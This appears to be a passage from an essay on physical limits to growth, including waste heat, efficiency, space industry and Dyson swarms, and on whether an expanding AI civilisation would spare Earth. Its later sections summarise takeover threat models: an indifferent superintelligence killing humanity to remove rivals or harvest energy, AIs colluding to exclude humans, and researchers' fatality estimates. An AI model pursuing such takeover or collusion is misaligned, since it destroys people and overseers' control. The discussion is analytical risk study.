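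Much of this sensitivity comes from an unrealistic assumption. In the model, output must keep growing at its past rate, and extra energy makes up for slow progress. Energy has so little weight in the formula that raising output by 1 per cent through energy alone takes about 65 per cent more energy. No firm would pay for that, so growth would slow instead.

Neither model describes an economy that builds its own workers. If output doubled every year, a decade of efficiency gains at 1.2 per cent a year would delay the limit by only about two months.

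### Efficiency

Halving the energy needed for each unit of output allows output to double once more without using more energy. That doubling takes 35 years at 2 per cent growth but only one year if output doubles yearly. Murphy observes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Turning iron ore into iron takes at least 7 million joules per kilogram, and good steelworks use about 20 million, so efficiency gains could allow only about one and a half more doublings of steel output on the same energy.

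Computers have much more room to improve. The physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Today's chips use at least several thousand times as much for a basic operation, so a civilisation that mainly wanted computation might double it a dozen times without using more energy.

Abbot and Malani object that limits on lamps and motors don't limit GDP, because a new pill or virtual experience can be worth a great deal and take little energy. Murphy had already argued in 2022 that if the economy kept growing while physical output stayed fixed, food and energy would eventually become almost free, and one person could afford to buy the entire supply. GDP may be limited, as he argues, but living things are affected by energy and land use, so an economy that grew only in pills and virtual experiences would leave them unharmed.

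Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will save more energy than it uses, by routing ships better and reducing conflict and bureaucracy. These savings can't exceed the 20 TW that people use now. Even if AI cut that by nine-tenths, energy use would return to its present level after 3.3 doublings.

### Moving industry off Earth

Industry that used its energy in space would also release its heat there. Abbot and Malani say this might avoid the waste-heat problem altogether, but they leave it out of their model. Zhu and Zhu warn that a data centre in a vacuum can cool itself only by radiation and would need fins covering several square kilometres. At 27°C, a flat sheet radiating from both sides would need a little over one square kilometre per gigawatt. Radiators for 1,280 TW would cover about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mongolia. Building them would be a huge task, but they would take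 up little of the available space.

Heat from launches is also a concern, but a smaller one. Suppose a rocket burns 500 million joules of fuel for each kilogram it delivers, and a data centre weighs 10 kg per kilowatt. After about two months in orbit, the data centre would have kept more heat away from Earth than its launch released.

Goods brought to Earth from deep space would release about 63 million joules of heat per kilogram as they fell. If people imported 30 billion tonnes a year, as much as they now add to their buildings, roads and machines, this would release about 60 TW. That is three times today's energy use, but would warm the planet by only about 0.1°C.

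The harder problem is timing. Suppose Earth's economy stops growing at 64 times its present energy use, when industry in space is a thousandth as large. If the space industry doubles every year, it will match Earth's in ten years, but for most of that time the combined economy will hardly grow. Those who refuse to wait will keep building on Earth, where only two more doublings of energy use would cause 7°C of warming. Moving off Earth could therefore save the biosphere only if somebody started building in space early or accepted a long pause in growth.

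Hein and Rudelle add that a space economy would need a large investment from Earth, which might not be possible if warming had already damaged the planet. If the space economy grew large enough, its solar collectors would have to let through the light that Earth's plants need.

### Sunshades, and stopping

Mirrors in space could offset waste heat by blocking sunlight. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that blocking 2 per cent of sunlight would take mirrors weighing about 10 million tonnes. In one of their cases, this lets energy use roughly double again, which would add only a year of growth if energy use were doubling yearly. If mirrors blocked all sunlight, energy use could go through about twelve and a half doublings without warming the planet, but Earth would be completely dark. Plants use only visible light, so a shade that blocked just the infrared could remove about half of the Sun's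 heat without reducing their energy supply. That would still allow only two or three doublings.

Ending growth in energy use is the only remedy for waste heat that works indefinitely. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) considers ten scenarios for the next thousand years, and in all of them energy use stays below what sunlight supplies to Earth. The scenarios show that people can imagine an advanced civilisation with limited energy use, but not that one is likely. Murphy thinks energy use may peak within decades, long before waste heat becomes a serious concern.

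Zhu and Zhu argue that halting the growth of intelligence would contradict the nature of life, because living systems evolve to use more energy. But an oak eventually stops growing, and a mature forest uses about the same amount of sunlight each year. Zhu and Zhu also want energy use to stop growing, since their preferred path would keep total heat output near today's level while AI expands within that limit.

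### Machines that tolerate heat

Most of these papers assume that an economy would stop growing at the point where people can't survive. An economy run by machines might not have to. Ordinary silicon chips can work at close to 100°C, and silicon carbide chips at several hundred. Heat would still make machines less efficient. At 100°C, a solar panel produces about a third less power than at 15°C, and the minimum energy for erasing a bit is 30 per cent higher. But increasing energy use from 240 to 6,000 times today's level would give the machines 25 times as much energy, which would far outweigh these losses.

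A runaway greenhouse would give them a better reason to stop. If their heat output equalled absorbed sunlight, the oceans would evaporate in about a thousand years. The surface could then become hotter than 1,000°C, which would melt aluminium and ruin electronics. Machines that planned that far ahead would limit their heat on Earth to some 600 to 1,300 times what people release now. That limit is one or two doublings past the heat output that would cause 7°C of warming, so machines that stayed within it could still kill most forests and make much of the planet too hot for people.

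## Whether an expanding civilisation would leave Earth alone

A machine economy that stopped growing just short of a runaway greenhouse would be protecting its own electronics. It might stop much sooner to protect life on Earth if it would lose almost nothing by stopping. Bradbury argued in 1999 that Earth had too little to offer a superintelligence. Some people who want faster AI development now argue similarly that the solar system is so large that powerful machines would not need Earth.

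### How small Earth's share is

Earth catches a fraction R²/4d² of the Sun's light, where R is its radius and d is its distance from the Sun (1.5 × 10^11 metres). That comes to 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion. A civilisation that left Earth its sunlight and collected all the rest would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy.

How much material a civilisation would give up by sparing Earth depends on whether it can mine the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of all mass within four light-years. Earth has three millionths of the Sun's mass. But the civilisation could not mine the Sun at first, and Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. Sparing it would therefore mean giving up about half of the most convenient supply of iron and silicon. If the civilisation later learned to mine the Sun, which contains nearly 5,000 Earth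 masses of elements heavier than helium, the loss would become trivial.

Keeping people alive would take far less energy than keeping the whole Earth lit. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, and crops that turned 1 per cent of their light into food could supply that from 80 TW. If an AI set aside a trillionth of the Sun's output for humanity, that would be 380 TW, more than enough to feed everyone in sealed habitats. Keeping the whole Earth lit would take 450 times as much. An AI could therefore easily choose to spare humanity without sparing the biosphere, though most of the debate treats the two as one decision.

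### A low price without a motive

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that losing little by leaving Earth its sunlight would not give a superintelligence a reason to do so. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, was $77. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but he has no reason to. A superintelligence with other uses for sunlight would do slightly better by taking all of it.

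Yudkowsky also doubted that people could keep their sunlight by trading for it. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't show that people could use Earth's sunlight to make something a superintelligence would value more than what it could make with the same light. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

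The comparison with Arnault is imperfect, because he does give to charity and people who want to keep Earth are asking for something they already have. Still, it is enough to support Yudkowsky's point, which is only that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect an AI to spare Earth unless the AI cares at least slightly about life there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would have aims nobody chose, because developers train AI systems instead of writing out their goals. They argue that keeping people alive would rarely be the best way to achieve those aims. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his forecast applies to AI built with anything like current methods and understanding. The two don't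 oppose expansion itself. Mindplex's critical review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, quotes their footnote that life from Earth "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder".

In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gave three reasons why a completely indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth. First, it would burn living things as fuel whenever they yielded more energy than they took to collect. Asteroids and sunlight offer far more energy, but the AI could use those as well. Second, it might cut off the sunlight by surrounding the Sun with collectors. Third, people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so the first would have a motive to get rid of them.

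The third reason gives an AI no motive to harm a forest, and it may not be a strong reason to kill people either. Carl Shulman, who works on AI risk, argued that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would use few resources compared with feeding that person.

### Kindness, trade and reputation

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied to Soares that even very weak preferences would decide whether an AI spared people, because he estimated that doing so would take only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on endangered animals and on gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be just as messy, with a fair chance that some of them favour the species that built it.

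Human history offers only limited support for the hope that a little kindness would lead an expanding civilisation to spare Earth. People clearly devote more than a millionth of their resources to wildlife, yet the mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was. A little kindness is often not enough to protect a forest once somebody wants the land.

Soares replied that a slight concern for "something kinda like humans" might not keep actual humans alive. He compared it to people who set out to preserve nature but first changed it to end wild animals' suffering, so that only a facsimile survived. This is a serious problem for the biosphere. Many fish and insects produce thousands of young, nearly all of which soon die, so an AI that cared about individual animals might want to redesign the living world or shut it down. An AI that cared about species and landscapes would want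 to leave it much as it is.

Christiano also suggested a strange kind of trade. If people did build an AI that shared their values, they could later simulate unfriendly AIs that believed they had just defeated humanity, and reward those that behaved kindly. A real AI that had just won couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it might spare people in case it was, since doing so would take few resources. According to another argument, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, a mind that helps the weak gains evidence that similar minds elsewhere do so too, perhaps in ways that serve its own goals. Soares wrote that this had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

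An AI might also expect to meet other powerful civilisations and worry about how they would judge its treatment of its makers. But if those civilisations cared only about how it treated equals, they might not hold the deaths of powerless people against it.

Even if such bargains work, they might not keep Earth's biosphere alive. Soares thought it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. It could also store the genomes of other species. At the density of DNA, the genomes of ten million species, at a billion letters each, would weigh about 20 millionths of a gram. An AI that wanted the option of selling Earth's life could store the genomes and use the planet for something else.

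Despite his optimism, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AIs, because gaining a few days can matter enormously to one side in a war. Weaker AIs might also kill many people while taking over, and some AIs might dislike humans or want to turn Earth into a data centre.

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave "extremely rough" estimates for a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. He first gave a 50 per cent chance that it would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and about a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to perhaps 20 per cent and gave a 40 per cent chance that more than half would die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also says that large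 numbers of deaths are likely but complete extinction is unlikely.

All these estimates concern people, so we can't use them as odds for the biosphere. But Christiano also thought the by-products of rapid industry were a much more important danger than a shell of collectors around the Sun, and that remark applies to other living things too.

### The first decades

The tiny fractions in these arguments apply to a civilisation that already controls the Sun's output. At the beginning, all its industry is on Earth, so leaving Earth alone would mean giving up its only mines, factories and power stations.

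An expanding civilisation would give up less by leaving Earth alone once industry elsewhere could take over. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They took the idea from Bradbury's unpublished work on dismantling planets. Mercury gets plenty of sunlight, unlike the outer bodies he had wanted to use first.

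The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the energy collected reaches the machines and that a tenth of that is used to launch material into space. They also assume that turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years, and that half of the planet's material is suitable for making collectors. On these assumptions, the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of it in the last four years.

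We can see why from the output of a single collector. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre. After losses, a square metre of collector supplies 3,000 watts, of which 300 are used to launch material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, so 300 watts can launch roughly a tonne a year. Half of that becomes about 135 square metres of new collector, at 3.92 kg per square metre. With no delay, the swarm would grow at a rate of 135 a year, but by Binder's delay equation, the five-year processing delay makes its doubling time between eight and nine months. If processing took one year instead of five, the whole job would take about ten years.

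By the same arithmetic, the swarm would match humanity's present energy use after 11 years and all the sunlight Earth absorbs after about 20, so Earth would remain an important source of energy for about 20 years. The calculation leaves out the time needed to reach Mercury. NASA's Messenger probe took more than six years to enter orbit there.

Earth might not have 20 years, because an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach 64 times today's level, enough for about 2°C of warming, after six years. With Binder's slower start, it would take about 11 years. The swarm wouldn't produce that much power until its sixteenth year. If people stopped industrial growth on Earth at 64 times today's energy use and waited for the swarm to produce as much, they would wait between four and ten years, even if the first panels reached Mercury at the start of the boom. If a civilisation that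 wanted to protect Earth initially landed a thousand times as many panels, the swarm would reach that output in its eighth year, which would shorten or eliminate the wait.

A civilisation without rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries about one of those out of reach each year, so a ten-year wait would lose about ten. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay a fast-growing AI by more like a month than a year. A month's delay would put about a twelfth of a galaxy out of reach, or 2 × 10^-11 of the total, which is within his range.

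But if a rival kept doubling every year during the ten-year wait, it would be a thousand times larger than the civilisation that waited. How much a civilisation would lose by sparing Earth in those years therefore depends mostly on whether it has competitors.

Earth could be in danger again once the swarm was complete, because a tenth of the swarm's power would be enough to pull the planet apart in less than seven months. Building the collectors wouldn't require Earth's metal, because half of Mercury would supply enough material to make them half a millimetre thick, and Armstrong and Sandberg think most of the collecting area could be film hundreds of times thinner. But a civilisation that wanted as much computronium (matter arranged for computing) as possible might well want the metal.

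### Whether the collectors would darken Earth

A swarm at Mercury's distance would lie between Earth and the Sun. Letting Earth's light through would be harder than Earth's 4.5 × 10^-10 share of the sunlight suggests, because the Sun isn't a point. Light from its whole disc converges on Earth, and at Mercury's distance that light passes through a circle about 430,000 km in radius. The circle covers one part in 73,000 of the swarm's area, which is 30,000 times Earth's share of the sunlight. Collectors farther out could catch the light that came through and missed Earth, but they would complicate the system.

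To keep sunlight reaching Earth, each collector would have to turn edge-on whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun. A permanent gap in the swarm wouldn't work, because collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days and the gap would drift out of line with Earth. Turning the collectors should be easy for machines that can steer a whole swarm without collisions, but it would happen only if someone wanted to keep Earth lit.

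If nobody did, Earth would have little time to adjust. A swarm covering 1 per cent of the Sun would eventually cool Earth by about 2°C. At the growth rate calculated above, the swarm would be complete less than five years after reaching that size.

With this design, Earth might not freeze once collectors surround the Sun, though Soares expects it to. The collectors and the machines they power must get rid of their energy as heat. If they radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared. Much of that would warm the upper air instead of the ground, so the surface temperature is hard to predict. Plants would die whether or not Earth froze, because they can't grow on infrared light from machines at a few hundred degrees.

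### Hanson's race to the frontier

Competition could defeat restraint even if most of the competitors wanted to spare Earth. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what happens when colonists spread between the stars and the first to arrive keeps each new place. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources for a while, and launch seeds towards other oases. If R is what a colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey, then the average number that survive is

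G = R / (C × A)

Colonists with the highest average speed lead the frontier, as long as each colony founds at least one surviving colony on average (G ≥ 1). Average speed is the distance covered in a generation divided by the time the generation takes. At the highest sustainable speed, G is exactly 1, because a lineage with a higher G could have gone faster by launching sooner or aiming farther.

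Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that half of them are lost every 10 light-years. The table shows three possible launch times for a colony, and the case of a colony that keeps half its resources for other uses.

| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
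| 5 | 2 | 10 light-years | 25 | 40% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100 light-years | 220 | 45.5% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 200 light-years | 500 | 40% |
| 20, keeping half its resources | 500 | 90 light-years | 200 | 45% |

The fastest colonists grow for about 20 years. Colonists who keep half their resources instead of spending them on speed travel only about 1 per cent slower, but after 10,000 years they are 45 light-years behind and the best oases are taken. Over many generations, the frontier fills with colonists who spend everything on speed, whatever the first colonists wanted. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves behind most of the slow-burning trunks.

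Hanson concluded that the expansion would miss some resource-rich places completely, and that our solar system might be one of them. But an expansion that started in our solar system could not miss it in this way. His model also implies that colonists selected for speed wouldn't leave home in earnest until growth there had slowed. By then, they might have used up whatever on Earth allowed fast growth.

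Hanson says his model requires that colonists' values vary, that colonies be free to act on those values, and that the process last long enough for selection to work. It also assumes that technology stays fixed and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis. He acknowledges that it omits later, slower waves of colonists and most forms of cooperation between colonies.

### One planet instead of a frontier

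Sparing a single planet would hardly set a civilisation back at the frontier. In the example above, giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of its resources would shorten a colony's 100-light-year jump by about 60,000 km, less than a sixth of the distance to the Moon. Only the home system would bear this loss, and only once. A ten-year delay at the start would matter much more if a rival was ready to leave, because the rival could reach every oasis first.

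Selection also needs many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg think colonists could reach nearly every star in two or three generations by aiming directly at distant galaxies instead of moving from star to star. *Space races* observes that evolution has many chances to act over Hanson's short jumps but few over long ones, which might favour different strategies. If so, the first colonists' motives would matter far more than they do in Hanson's model.

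*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* argues that filling every niche is a result of natural selection, not of life or intelligence as such, so minds that no longer evolve by natural selection needn't do it. But it also claims that an AI aiming to make spaceships would easily beat one aiming to make paperclips and would spread its values through the universe. That is also natural selection, and it favours the kind of expansion Hanson describes.

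Hanson's assumption that nobody can enforce property rights is reasonable between the stars. Hanson explained in a March 1998 message that once colonists get ahead of the rest, the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. On Earth, nobody can get that far ahead, because a signal can reach any point on the surface in less than a tenth of a second.

Wei Dai asked that month whether the pressure to expand might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, though he said somebody would have to build a model to find out. If the pressure did apply only at borders, Earth would be safest deep inside a large civilisation, but it couldn't be in that position in the early decades, when all the competitors would still be on Earth.

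Property rights can keep machines out of a forest, but the forest will still warm with the rest of the planet. If a hundred equal powers share Earth, each gains all the output from its own extra power stations but suffers only a hundredth of the harm from the warming they cause. Limiting heat therefore requires an agreement among everyone who produces it.

### Treaties, a single ruler and reserves

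Binder thinks agreements to hold back an automated economy would fail. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to a neighbouring state. If only the United States gave them up, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines, and the temptation to build them would never go away. He notes that when an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output.

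This is a strong argument against a treaty that forbids all growth, because the countries that obey it fall further behind every year. A treaty that limited growth only on Earth would be easier to keep. Its members could keep growing in space, so after the first few years they would no longer fall further behind by obeying it.

Those first years would still be risky. Suppose the members stopped at 64 times today's energy use and a country with 1 per cent of their industry broke away. Doubling every year, it would need nearly seven years to match them, and satellites could detect its heat long before then. The wait for Mercury is four to ten years, so the members might be able to hold out or intervene. But if a country with half the industry broke away, its industry would be twice as large as everyone else's combined after one year.

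Existing treaties offer little guidance. A 1991 protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans mining in Antarctica and has held so far, but mining there would hardly be profitable anyway.

A singleton would have no rivals, so the problem of defection would not arise. Leitl called a singleton unphysical, but Hanson (2008) treated it as an open question how strongly our descendants will coordinate. He wrote that their level of coordination will help determine whether they use up their environment as fast as possible or disturb it very little. A singleton could wait ten years for Mercury, but it would do so only if it wanted to keep Earth alive, so Soares's indifferent AI would be as dangerous without rivals as with them.

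Cooperation among several AIs wouldn't necessarily help living things either. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post noted that AIs could agree to split the gains from taking the biosphere apart and leave humans out of the negotiations. A treaty or a ruler would protect Earth only if at least one party with real power wanted it protected.

People are the most likely to want Earth left alone. A reader commenting on *On Eating the Sun* argued that under even a vaguely democratic system, most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, so they wouldn't let anyone dismantle the Sun. That seems right, and it is a much stronger motive than a trillionth part of kindness. But it protects Earth only as a home for people, and voters who want a pleasant climate may still let solar panels replace a rainforest. And this motive matters only while people remain in charge.

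If people lost control, Earth might survive as a reserve, but it couldn't defend itself. A group that controlled 1 per cent of a complete swarm would have seven million times as much usable power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is itself about 8,000 times what humanity uses now. The reserve's safety would depend on whether those who controlled the rest of the swarm used it to keep other machines from landing on Earth or blocking its light.
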